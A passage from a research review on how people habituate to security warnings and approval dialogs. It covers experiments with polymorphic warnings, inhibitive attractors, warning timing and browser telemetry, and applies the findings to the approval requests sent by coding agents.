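| Share location | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20 to 5.62) | 1.1 seconds faster | +0.10 |
| Install add-on | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89 to 4.24) | 0.7 seconds faster | +0.11 |
| Save program file | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14 to 7.34) | 0.5 seconds faster | +0.32 |
| Open macro spreadsheet | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18 to 1.92) | Almost none | +0.18 |
| Duck | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 0.2 seconds faster, not significant | −0.10, not significant |

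The evidence is clearest for the location request. Dismissing 14 harmless boxes first raised the share of people who clicked through it from about a quarter to nearly half, even though they had not yet seen that message in the task. For the add-on request, the confidence interval includes 1, and the result is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.047).

How much visual similarity matters is less clear. The two less similar messages showed no increase in click-through, but only about two people in each group clicked through the prompt to save a program. The interval for that message is so wide that it includes effects larger than the one for the location request. Response times fit the idea better, since the speed-up was greatest for the most similar message and shrank as similarity decreased. Vance and colleagues cite their mouse data in support of similarity, but by their own estimates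 cursor speed increased more for the two less similar messages than for the two more similar ones.

The messages also made different requests. Even among people who had seen no score boxes, far more clicked through the location and add-on requests than the other two. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt to save a program may have seemed out of place in the task. A cleaner test would show the same message in two designs, one resembling the score box.

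Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because people responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 score boxes as before any. The duck result is weaker evidence against habit, since a box that looks like the last 14 may trigger the same click in a way that a duck would not. Vance and colleagues concede that participants may have learned where and when to click, or become more absorbed in sorting the pictures.

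### From looking to deciding

The experiments all show the basic decline, but they are not independent. Anderson, Jenkins, Kirwan and Vance co-authored all of them, and *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* describes the same 15 people as the 2018 paper, so those two papers amount to one experiment. The 2020 study found the decline within a session in a new group of people, but it lasted one day and did not include polymorphic warnings. The scanner evidence on overnight recovery therefore comes only from those 15 people, all from one university.

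Participants in the five-day experiment saw about ten warnings a minute, while those in the phone experiment, the second half of the 2018 paper, saw fewer than five a day. Vance and colleagues argue that the higher rate makes for a tougher test, since a design that slows habituation at that rate should do at least as well under normal conditions. That may be true of comparisons between designs, but it doesn't help estimate how fast attention declines in ordinary use, because habituation depends on how closely the repetitions follow one another. A developer whose agent sends forty approval requests an hour falls between the two rates.

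They also argue that habituation is an automatic response of the brain and not wilful carelessness, so training users to try harder won't be enough. This is plausible, but a brain scan alone can't establish it. Deliberate choices also involve changes in brain activity, and a participant rating the same warning for the twentieth time might decide not to examine it because she remembers her answer. Better evidence that the process is automatic comes from earlier research on memory, which found that people look less even at pictures they don't consciously recognize.

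Participants in the scanner had to rate or classify what they saw, but nothing depended on their answers. Each warning also had the same wording every time, so they missed nothing new by looking less. In an agent's approval requests, the command changes, and a user who read the command but ignored the rest of the box would be safe. The earlier studies that changed the text of a familiar dialog test more directly whether people do this.

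Paying less attention to a warning does not always mean behaving less safely. Somebody may barely glance at a familiar warning and still turn back because she recognizes it and decided long ago to obey it, a possibility Vance and colleagues raise about their own first experiment. The carry-over experiment is closer to a real decision, since participants used their own computers and on average rated the messages as fairly realistic, but they were also working under time pressure for a bonus.

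## Experiments with warnings designed to hold attention

Experiments on whether better dialogs change people's behavior have mostly tested two kinds of design. Polymorphic warnings change their appearance, while inhibitive attractors block the risky choice until some time has passed or the user has attended to the key information. A few experiments have also attached consequences to careless answers.

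### New appearances

Anderson and colleagues built 12 variations of a warning and used brain scans to find which ones held attention best. Vance and colleagues list the four that held it best: a symbol such as an exclamation mark, a red background, an animation that makes the warning jiggle when it appears, and a zoom that makes it grow.

The second experiment in Vance and colleagues' 2018 paper tested whether varying a warning's appearance affects behaviour outside the laboratory. Every weekday for three weeks, students at an American university used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps from an online store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell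 their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on these permissions, and the researchers warned them that they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many apps that requested them.

Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to be included in the results. They saw an average of 4.7 warnings per weekday, and about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students and changed in appearance every time for the other 47. The researchers switched each of those 47 students to a new set of four designs every four days.

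Both groups began by refusing 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, adherence had fallen to 55% with static warnings and 76% with polymorphic ones. The weekly figures below follow from Vance and colleagues' statistical model. They are for a typical student who saw 4.7 warnings a day and exclude the model's separate term for recovery.

| Warning | Observed at start | Model, after week 1 | Model, after week 2 | Model, after week 3 | Observed at end |
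|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 87% | 81% | 69% | 54% | 55% |
| Polymorphic | 87% | 88% | 85% | 81% | 76% |

In the model, each static warning lowered the odds of refusing a forbidden app by about 2.7%, compared with about 1.2% for each polymorphic warning. The odds of refusing roughly doubled after a break of a day or more, though this was significant only on a one-sided test. As in the scanner experiment, polymorphic warnings did not produce a larger recovery than static ones.

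Nothing bad happened to students who installed a forbidden app, so the decline in adherence could be a cry-wolf effect, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that this was true of both groups, yet adherence stayed much higher in the group whose warnings changed appearance. That is a good argument that the changing appearance caused the difference between the groups, but it doesn't show what caused the decline in both. The analysis also covered only forbidden permissions, so it can't show whether the changing designs discouraged students from installing harmless apps too.

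The experiment is less informative about whether novelty wears off, because the researchers kept supplying new designs. Even so, adherence in the polymorphic group fell by 11 percentage points. If the fitted decline continued at the same rate, that group would reach 55% after a little over seven weeks. This extrapolates well beyond the data, but it suggests that changing a warning's appearance only delays the problem. A developer whose agent sends forty requests an hour would also see as many prompts in two hours as these students saw in three weeks, and so would exhaust any set of designs much sooner.

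### Shuffled options

Some warnings use a red background or a jiggle to make the user look. *Improving security decisions with polymorphic and audited dialogs* (Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, 2007) focuses more on the habitual click that follows. Its polymorphic dialogs keep changing the form of the answer they require and make the user wait before giving it.

*Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications* (Villamarín Salomón, 2009) describes a version for the email program Thunderbird. When a user tries to open a risky attachment, the dialog displays questions the program can't answer, such as whether the user recognizes the sender and was expecting the file. It then suggests what to do. One kind of dialog lists its options in a different order each time, and another activates an option only after a delay. The design draws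 on operant conditioning, the study of how rewards and punishments shape behaviour. A familiar dialog prompts the user to repeat the click that let them continue last time, and reordering the options disrupts that cue.

In a laboratory test, people who had started with weak security behaviour accepted significantly fewer unjustified risks with these dialogs. They accepted about as many justified risks as before and took about as long to finish their tasks. But the test compared the new dialogs with Thunderbird's standard dialog, which did not warn about unsafe attachments. The new dialogs added a warning, questions, advice, shuffling and delays at once, so the shuffling may have contributed little to the improvement. Villamarín Salomón saw no sign that the benefit faded while users dealt with up to eight unjustified risks. Most earlier tests had used fewer, but an office worker might meet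 far more in a year.

### Blocking the risky choice

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, designed attractors to draw the user's eyes to the one field in a dialog that matters most for the decision, such as the name of a program's publisher. They tested five basic designs:

- **Animated connector:** a yellow highlight starts behind a few words on the risky button, such as "this publisher", and spreads to the key field over two seconds. It becomes inhibitive only when the button stays disabled for a while.
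- **Progressive reveal:** the text in the key field disappears and returns letter by letter over four seconds, and the button works only once all of it is back.
- **Swipe:** the user has to move the mouse across the text from left to right.
- **Type:** the user has to retype the text and can't paste it.
- **Request:** a small second box asks the user to look at the field and click "OK".

The designs take effect only when the mouse moves over the risky button, and users can always cancel straight away. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested a version that put the key text in yellow on black, following American guidelines for physical warning signs.

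In their first experiment, they hid the purpose from participants, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to review three online games. The third game's website, which the researchers ran, displayed a convincing imitation of a Windows dialog that asked to install Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. In all, 2,277 people saw the dialog, once each. In the second experiment, they used the same deception with 573 people, but the dialog asked for permission for the game either to store a website cookie or to access all the files on the computer.

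The table shows the share of people who went ahead with each of the designs that appeared in both experiments.

| Design | Installed from fake publisher | Installed from Microsoft | Allowed access to all files | Allowed a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 38% | 62% |
| Connector with 5-second delay | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Connector and reveal | 34% | 64% | 32% | 44% |
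| Connector and swipe | 32% | 67% | 30% | 49% |
| Type | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

People who saw the plain dialog were about as willing to install software from the fake publisher as from the real one. The best attractors cut installations from the fake publisher by about half while hardly affecting those from the real one. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues judged each design by whether it widened the gap between the two installation rates, because a drop in both would have meant only that the dialog had become a nuisance. By that measure, every inhibitive design they assessed except the swipe on its own did significantly better than the plain dialog.

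The results for permissions are weaker. Retyping cut dangerous approvals from 51% to 7%, but also cut harmless ones from 57% to 23%. Extending the delay from five seconds to ten reduced both by similar amounts, which suggests that some people were giving up instead of reading. Only the typing design did significantly better than the plain dialog, and only when the researchers left out people who could say afterwards what they had approved. The researchers nevertheless conclude that inhibitive attractors in general significantly reduce dangerous permissions. With about 30 to 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed real benefits.

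Yellow-on-black text did surprisingly well in both experiments without delaying the user. But participants had not seen it before, and repetition should weaken a design that works by standing out.

### After many repetitions

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by habituating people on purpose. They asked 872 people to spend five minutes answering as many copies of one dialog as they could. At first, only the "yes" button worked, and the key field showed how many dialogs the person had dismissed. After 150 seconds, the text in that field changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The researchers measured the share of people who pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared.

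| Design | Dialogs answered before the change (median) | Seconds on the first dialog (median) | Seconds on the last dialog before the change (median) | Responded at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 54 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 14% |
| Yellow on black | 50 | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Connector with delay | 15 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 59% |
| Connector and reveal | 15 | 13.5 | 7.4 | 56% |
| Connector and swipe | 18 | 29.7 | 4.5 | 43% |
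| Swipe | 17 | 37.0 | 5.1 | 58% |
| Type | 6 | 57.9 | 15.9 | 73% |

The yellow-on-black text lost its advantage. With either that design or the plain dialog, about six people in ten never pressed "no", though doing so would have let them leave early on full pay. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe the gain from inhibitive attractors as two- to threefold, and their figures show a three- to fivefold gain over the plain dialog alone.

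Inhibitive designs take longer to answer, so people saw far fewer of them in 150 seconds, and the typing group had seen only about six when the text changed. To partly control for this, the researchers added groups that saw the plain or yellow-on-black dialog just 22 times. Those groups did no better than 20%, so unequal exposure probably doesn't explain the advantage of designs that people had seen 15 to 18 times. There is more doubt about typing, because that group had seen so few dialogs.

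Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014), in *Harder to Ignore?*, repeated the experiment with different amounts of habituation. People answered the dialog 1, 3 or 20 times, or for 150 seconds, before the text changed. Without an attractor, the share who responded to the change fell to a third as exposure increased. Some attractors also lost part of their effect, but the two that made people interact with the text, by swiping or typing, showed no decline.

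Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, reran part of that experiment using the original software. They kept the plain and swipe designs and dropped the 150-second condition. These are the shares of people who responded to the change the first time, calculated from the counts that Busse and colleagues give for both studies:

| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swipe, 2014 | Swipe, 2019 |
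|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In 2019, people who had to swipe were still more than twice as likely to respond after 20 dialogs as those who saw the plain dialog. But the swipe no longer seemed immune to habituation. Its success rate fell from 55% after 1 dialog to 37% after 20, whereas in 2014 it had barely changed. A simple test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the 2019 drop. Busse and colleagues did not make that comparison, but they did find that the swipe group's result after 20 dialogs was significantly worse than in 2014. They suggest that the people who take paid online tasks may have changed over the years, or become more used to experiments.

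People can learn to move a mouse across a line of text without reading it, so one would expect a decline. Retyping is harder to do by reflex because the words to type change with the content. The replication did not include the typing design, so the evidence for that design's resilience comes from the 2014 result.

### Audits, prizes and money

Another approach gives people a reason to read the dialog without changing its appearance. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón's audited dialogs warn users that the organization's auditors will see their answers. In Villamarín Salomón's email version, a final confirmation box appears before the answers go to the auditors. Users who keep accepting unjustified risks face penalties, including a suspension during which the only message they can open is the notice that they failed the audit.

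In a follow-up, Villamarín-Salomón and his co-author reported that people answered polymorphic dialogs more thoughtfully, and that audits with penalties improved their answers further. They also tested rewards for secure behaviour, which in the dissertation were praise and prizes. The improvement lasted through several weeks in which people did not use the software that gave the rewards. The samples seem to have been small, since the dissertation compares opinions of the penalty system between groups of seven and eight people.

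Audits also need auditors who can tell a reasonable answer from a careless one. Busse and colleagues consider the approach unrealistic for much of the internet because of this extra work. A company could perhaps audit a sample of its employees' approvals, but a person using an agent at home has nobody to check her answers. People who fear a penalty may also refuse too much. Acceptance of justified risks did not fall significantly in the dissertation's test of polymorphic dialogs, but that test did not include audits.

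Busse and colleagues used money to create consequences without auditors. In their main experiment, 1,236 people had to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse messages signed by "Unknown". Some earned 2.5 or 10 cents for each correct acceptance, up to 50 cents, and lost everything they had earned if they accepted a message from "Unknown". Others had no bonus. (The researchers later offered everybody the full amount.)

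The bonus reduced wrong acceptances by 12 percentage points at the lower rate and 14 at the higher one. People in both bonus groups could lose at most 50 cents, which may be why the rate made so little difference. People who lost more the first time were slightly more careful afterwards. These results fit the idea that some careless clicking is a reasoned choice to ignore the warning, since higher stakes changed people's behaviour while the dialog looked the same.

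The swipe made no significant difference on its own in this experiment, but it almost cancelled the 16-point rise in errors among people who had first answered 20 harmless dialogs. Habituation may not fully explain that rise, because the researchers also made bad messages much rarer for this group than for people who had answered only one harmless dialog, to keep their frequency consistent with the practice phase. People miss rare dangers more often anyway, so the swipe may have reduced errors caused by rarity as much as errors caused by repetition.

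### The price of attention

Busse and colleagues doubt that swiping becomes as quick as the earlier work suggested. Their participants took a median of 4.7 seconds on the twentieth swipe dialog, compared with 3.9 seconds in the 2014 study. But they were also slower with the plain dialog, so swiping added about 2.7 seconds in both studies. In the 2013 experiment, it added about 4 seconds.

For a developer who answers forty requests an hour, an extra 2.7 seconds per request adds up to less than two minutes. The connector with a delay, at about 6.4 extra seconds, would take a little over four minutes. Retyping, at about 15, would take ten, or more if the agent's commands are longer than the short messages in the experiment. Busse and colleagues report that participants in the earlier studies also found retyping annoying. A developer who loses ten minutes an hour to a dialog has a strong reason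 to turn it off.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest requiring retyping only where a mistake would be particularly severe. An agent could ask its user to type the name of a database before deleting it, but list a folder without asking for confirmation. This limits the total time and effort, and people see the strongest design too rarely to get used to it. However, people who rarely see it may also be slow to complete it. The quick times in these experiments came from people who had just practised, and the first swipe took 37 seconds, largely because people had to learn how to do it. Another drawback is that if the software misclassifies a dangerous command as routine, the user never sees the stronger dialog.

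### Reading without understanding

The third experiment and its successors measured whether people noticed a plain instruction. That is a fair test of attention, but people also have to understand a real warning. The fake-publisher experiment shows that people can notice a warning and still make a bad decision.

Afterwards, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to pick the publisher's name from a list. With the plain dialog, 53 of 87 people installed the fake software, and only 9 of the 53 recognized the misspelled name. With the design that required typing the name, 31 of 96 people installed it, and 23 of the 31 recognized the name. The other eight didn't, even though they had just typed "Miicr0s0ft". Retyping cut the share of people who installed the software without recognizing the name from 51% to 8%, but the share who recognized the false name and installed the software anyway rose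 from 10% to 24%.

The researchers acknowledged that some of the informed installers may have been curious about an unfamiliar dialog. In pilot tests, people who noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. They had read the dialog and reasoned from a false belief, so making them look harder would not have helped. The researchers therefore added a sentence to the plain dialog saying that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognize. Installations from the fake publisher fell from 61% to 43%, while those from Microsoft stayed at about 64%. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

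Another version shortened the button text to "install the software" and "cancel the installation", and moved the warning about giving the publisher control of the computer into the body of the dialog. With this version, 48% installed the fake software and 77% installed the genuine software. The gap was significantly wider than with the plain dialog, and users didn't have to wait or swipe. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues dropped both versions from later experiments because other designs had done better against the fake publisher, so their work doesn't show whether clearer wording still helps after people have seen it repeatedly.

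Better explanations don't always lead to better decisions either. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2011), an earlier online study with 733 participants, found that some redesigned warnings significantly improved people's understanding and their motivation to take the safest action. But it could not show that people responded differently to high and low risks. If a warning makes people more cautious about everything, more of them will follow it, but they won't be any better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

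An attractor can only direct attention to information that the dialog contains. Grigorev would not have learned from retyping "terraform destroy" that the command would also remove the live platform. He might have realized this if the dialog had listed what the command was about to delete and made him type the name of the production database.

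## Experiments on when a warning appears

Users can misjudge a request if the dialog appears while they are busy, even if it names the production database. Suppose an approval request pops up while a developer is copying a six-digit code from one window to another. She has to hold the code in working memory, the small amount of information people keep in mind by attending to it or repeating it. That leaves her less capacity to judge the request. Psychologists call this dual-task interference. Unlike habituation, which needs repetition, it can impair a person's response to the first message they see.

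*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes two accounts of what happens when people do two tasks at once. On the capacity-sharing account, people divide limited attention between the tasks, so each gets less. On the bottleneck account, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done worse. Both accounts predict that people will judge a message better after a task than during it.

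Besides timing a warning to suit the user's workload, designers can vary how close it comes to the risky act and whether the user can still stop the act when the warning appears. A moment that is good in one of these respects may be bad in another.

### A warning during a memory task

In their first experiment, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people while they answered warnings about the permissions a browser extension was requesting. Participants had first learned which permissions were malicious, and had to repeat a quiz until they classified every one correctly. They then answered 18 warnings in each of three conditions, with about seven seconds for each warning:

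- **During the task:** participants memorized a seven-digit code, answered a warning and then picked out the code from a list.
- **After the task:** they memorized the code, picked it out and then answered a warning.
- **Warning only:** there was no code to remember.

Participants went against their training on 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted the memory task, but on only 8.8% of those that followed it. With no memory task, they did so on 7.4%, which was not significantly different from the 8.8%. The statistical test treats the 432 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from the same 24 people. The gap between warnings during and after the task is large enough that it would probably still be significant in a stricter test.

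The scans focused on the medial temporal lobe, a region that helps people recall facts, such as which permissions are malicious. It was less active when a warning interrupted the memory task than when participants only had to answer warnings. People with a larger drop in activity also tended to have a larger increase in mistakes. The correlation was 0.52, so differences in the drop accounted for about 27% of the variation in that increase. This estimate is imprecise because, with 24 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.15 to 0.76.

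The scans are less direct evidence for the benefit of waiting. In the main comparison, Jenkins and colleagues compared brain activity during warnings that interrupted the task with activity while people in the other condition rehearsed the code with no warning on screen. A supplementary analysis of warnings that followed the task found activity similar to that in the warning-only condition.

### Nine moments for one message

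The second experiment used a real security message, in which a cleanup tool in Google's Chrome browser asked for permission to remove unwanted software. Jenkins and colleagues worked with the engineers who developed the tool. They recruited 856 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for what looked like a job archiving online videos. Participants watched a 30-second commercial, went to a second website and summarized the video in at least 25 words. They then waited ten seconds for the site to process it, received a confirmation code and entered it on another page to get paid.

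Each participant saw an imitation of the cleanup message once, at one of nine moments. About 95 people saw it at each.

| Moment | Share who ignored the message |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a page to load | 22% |
| Waiting for the site to process the video | 24% |
| Just after the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On switching to the second website | 46% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74% |
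| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While transferring the confirmation code | 87% |

People ignored the message significantly less often at each of the first five moments than at any of the other four. In a survey afterwards, they said they had been less busy at those five moments. People who responded at those moments moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which Jenkins and colleagues interpret as a sign that they were thinking about the message.

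People ignored about a quarter of the messages that appeared during a wait, compared with nearly half of those that appeared between two activities. These differences were also significant. People may already be thinking about the next step when they finish a video, but they have little else to do while a page loads.

The message stayed on screen until the participant answered it or closed the page. Someone who saw it at the tenth word of the summary still had at least 15 words to write, and someone who saw it during the video had another 20 seconds to watch. They could have answered at a convenient point later, but most never did. This suggests that when a message first appears at a bad moment, people tend not to return to it at a better moment.

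The experiment measured whether people responded, regardless of how well. Jenkins and colleagues counted "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message after suspecting it was malware. That is sensible, but it means a reflexive dismissal also counted as attention, so the results can't be read as adherence rates.

Distracted people may also accept a message instead of ignoring it. In exploratory research by Williams, people were more likely to accept fraudulent update messages that interrupted a demanding memory task than similar messages shown afterwards, though the effect depended on what the message said. This is compatible with the Chrome result if busy people do whatever gets them back to work soonest. People could ignore the Chrome message, but a developer whose agent has stopped for approval can't get more work out of it until she answers, and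 the quickest answer is to approve.

### Finding a natural break

Older research on interruptions mostly concerned their effect on the interrupted work. According to Jenkins and colleagues, this research found that interruptions lower productivity, increase stress and make tasks take longer. It also found that choosing a better moment reduces the harm. Iqbal and Bailey (2010), for instance, linked the delivery of notifications to the structure of the user's task. Holding a request until a natural break could therefore both disturb the user's work less and get a more careful answer.

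Breaks in a user's work can be hard to detect. Jenkins and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers had not settled on the best way to identify opportune moments for a warning, and they chose the moments they tested partly because a browser could recognize them. Software can detect that a page is loading or a video has ended, but it can't easily detect that a developer has just worked out why a test fails.

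Coding agents complicate this further. Although the wait while an agent works seems like an ideal time for a message, a user who waits long will probably start on something else. The next approval request will then interrupt her, perhaps in the middle of a sentence, even if the agent has just finished a step.

### Closeness to the risky act

A warning can come at a quiet moment but too far from the decision it concerns. Egelman, Tsai and colleagues (2009), in *Timing is everything?*, studied this in a laboratory with online shoppers. They controlled where and when information about each website's privacy appeared, as well as the sites' privacy levels, the prices and the products. They found that timing significantly affected how much extra people would pay for better privacy. Timing mattered less when people were willing to look at several websites, perhaps because they had not yet chosen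 one and could still use information that appeared late.

*Noticeable Contextual Indicators*, a design pattern based on Egelman's work, recommends putting the information next to the options while the user is choosing between them. It cautions against showing it before the user faces the decision or afterward, because either way the user has to decide without it.

In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) tested the effect of placing warnings close to the links in phishing emails, which lead people to fake websites to steal their passwords or money. Without mentioning security, they asked 701 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check whether the links in ten emails worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link. Each of six groups of about 100 people saw a different warning, and a seventh group saw none.

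| Warning | When it appeared | Phishing links followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 77% |
| Banner above the email | On opening the email | 44% |
| Beside the link | On opening the email | 34% |
| Beside the link | When the mouse reached the link | 30% |
| Beside the link, with the email's own link disabled | On opening the email | 16% |
| Full-page browser warning | After the click | 12% |
| Beside the link, with the email's own link disabled | When the mouse reached the link | 9% |

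Warnings beside the link did significantly better than the banner. People who saw the banner hovered over links more and spent longer on the phishing links, which suggests they had noticed the warning and were looking for the problem. But they still followed the phishing links more often. The warnings beside the link didn't discourage people from using safe links, which every group clicked at about the same rate.

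This is better evidence about where a warning should appear than about when. When the warning was beside the link, showing it from the start or only when the mouse reached the link made no significant difference. Disabling the email's own link had a larger effect than moving the warning. People could then proceed only by clicking the true address inside the warning, which made this design a kind of inhibitive attractor. But a reflexive click on the original link also did nothing, so some of the improvement may not have required extra attention.

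The browser warning appeared after the click and did about as well as the best of the others, which fits poorly with the view that a warning should come before the click. Petelka and colleagues suspect that their cover story helped, because someone who is only checking links can reach a full-page warning, conclude that the link is bad and move on. Someone who expects to find a bank statement behind the link has more reason to continue past the warning.

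None of the warnings in that experiment were false alarms. *Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, reports a follow-up with 1,320 people in which one of the 15 emails had a warning on a harmless link. The study compared disabling the email's own link with making people wait two to five seconds before they could click. Disabling the link worked better than a delay, and the combination worked best, but these measures also kept people away from the harmless link. People who faced a delay were slightly more likely to follow that link, and they looked at suspicious links for longer.

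### When a good moment comes too late

A late warning can still be useful if the act can be reversed. In research on spyware, Good, Mulligan and Konstan (2007), in *Noticing Notice*, studied 222 people deciding whether to install software. Adding a short summary of what a program did to the usual licence agreement significantly reduced installations when people saw it beforehand. When they saw it after installing, a significant number removed the program, though removing spyware doesn't bring back any data it has already sent.

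The Chrome message concerned software already on the computer, so a minute's delay would rarely matter much, but a warning about a phishing link can't wait until the user has finished with her email. Designers of cockpit alerts face a similar conflict when they suppress some alerts during take-off, as the section after next describes.

As a rough estimate, delaying a warning until the next good moment prevents more harm than showing it at once if (1 − *q*)*w* is greater than *n*. Here *n* is the share of people who respond to an immediate warning, *w* is the share who respond to a delayed one, and *q* is the share of cases in which the harm is complete before the delayed warning appears. This assumes that any response before the harm is complete prevents it. In the Chrome experiment, 22% of people responded to a message shown while they were typing and 78% to one shown while they waited for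 a page to load. At those rates, delay is better if the harm is complete in fewer than about 72% of cases. A message about outdated software can therefore usually wait, but a delayed warning about a command that deletes a database in two seconds would come too late.

A confirmation request avoids part of this conflict, because the action doesn't start until the user answers. If an agent holds its request until the developer finishes her sentence, the database is still there. But the agent is idle while it waits, and one that stops for ten minutes to wait for a break may be more annoying than one that interrupts. The full conflict remains when the agent acts first and reports at the next break, or when the danger is already under way, as when a faulty program is overwriting files while the request waits.

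Saving requests for a quiet moment also has drawbacks. The user then sees them close together, and closely spaced repetition tends to deepen habituation. Asking earlier, for example by seeking approval for a whole plan instead of each step (covered in a later section), can also reach the user at a good moment, but the decisive detail may not exist yet. Grigorev's agent unpacked the old file partway through the work, so a plan approved at the start might not have mentioned it.

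### Timing and repeated exposure

These experiments provide little evidence on whether good timing slows habituation. Each person in the Chrome experiment saw one message, and people in the first phishing experiment saw at most three warnings. As they saw more warnings, they became less likely to follow phishing links, but they also looked less, spending less time hovering over those links. Petelka and colleagues offer both habituation and growing reliance on the warnings as explanations, and reliance was reasonable because every warning was correct.

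The brain-imaging participants saw 54 warnings in about an hour, but Jenkins and colleagues report averages for each condition, not how answers changed from the first warning to the eighteenth. The benefit could have shrunk with repetition without this showing in the averages.

Jenkins and colleagues quote Ka-Ping Yee, who argued in 2004 that interrupting people with prompts trains them to dismiss prompts quickly and carelessly. If he is right, people should keep paying attention for longer to messages that don't interrupt their work, because they get less practice at dismissing them. But a well-timed message is still just as repetitive and just as similar to other messages. In Wagner's account of habituation, people come to expect a stimulus in familiar surroundings. If so, a message that always appears during the same wait might lose its effect there sooner.

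An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by showing two groups the same messages at the same average rate for several weeks, one group during tasks and the other during waits. If Yee is right, the gap between the groups should widen over time. Switching the groups at the end would show whether people who had learned to dismiss messages during tasks kept dismissing them during waits.

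## Records from browsers, phones and login prompts

Most participants in the experiments above were doing small paid tasks and had little to lose. Records from browsers and phones cover millions of decisions with real consequences, and they do not always match the experimental results.

### How often people proceed past browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. These were phishing warnings, malware warnings about websites that might infect the computer, and certificate warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the real website. Each warning filled the page and let users leave or click through.

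| Warning | Click-through rate, Firefox | Click-through rate, Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates. Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% to 60% of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning, and a replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues found 80%. But 46% of the people in the replication said they had proceeded because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another study, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those who used their own login details.

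Akhawe and Felt conclude that warnings can protect most users in practice, since a majority heeded five of the six. But the exception, Chrome's certificate warning, made up about two-thirds of all the warnings in the study. Weighted by the number of warnings, the overall click-through rate was about 53%. The Firefox certificate figure is the least reliable of the six, since it comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions. The study is still good evidence that a browser warning can work.

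Some of the six rates are also better measures of unsafe behaviour than others. Malware and phishing warnings were hardly ever false, so nearly everybody who clicked through one took a real risk. Certificate warnings often result from a badly configured website or a wrongly set clock, according to Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them*. The telemetry could not distinguish these false alarms from attacks, so it can't be used to calculate the warnings' predictive value or the users' catch rate. As with approval rates, a click-through rate of 70% could reflect widespread carelessness or good judgement.

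### Whether common warnings wore people out

Akhawe and Felt also looked for signs of warning fatigue. Chrome's certificate warning named the problem: the browser didn't trust the certificate's issuer, the certificate belonged to a different web address, or the certificate had expired. People clicked through the most common error most often and fastest.

| Problem | Share of certificate warnings | Click-through rate | Time within which about half of the click-throughs occurred |
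|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong address | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

This pattern is consistent with fatigue but is weak evidence for it. It covers only three kinds of error, and the shares describe all users together, while habituation happens to individuals. The 16.7 million certificate warnings appeared on about 4.5 million copies of Chrome, an average of fewer than four each over about five weeks. A few people may have seen dozens, but the typical user probably saw too few in that time to tire of any one kind.

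Causation could also run the other way. Someone who leaves a website because of a warning sees it once. Chrome did not save decisions permanently, so someone who decides that the site is safe and returns every working day may see the warning twenty times a month and click through each time. An error that occurs on sites people keep using will therefore become both common and often ignored, even if nobody's attention changes. Returning visitors would also click quickly, since they already know what the page says.

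Akhawe and Felt considered a related explanation, that untrusted issuers mostly appear on unimportant websites. They rejected it because the type of error made little difference in Firefox, where 87% of people confirmed an exception for an untrusted issuer and about 80% did so for each of the other two. But the Firefox figures cover only people who had already clicked twice to reach the final dialog. Most of those who took the warning seriously had probably left by then, which would shrink any difference between the errors.

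*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) found that click-through did not change among people who saw a certificate warning repeatedly during a ten-day experiment. Ten days may be too short to detect a gradual change, and longtime Chrome users might have habituated before the experiment began.

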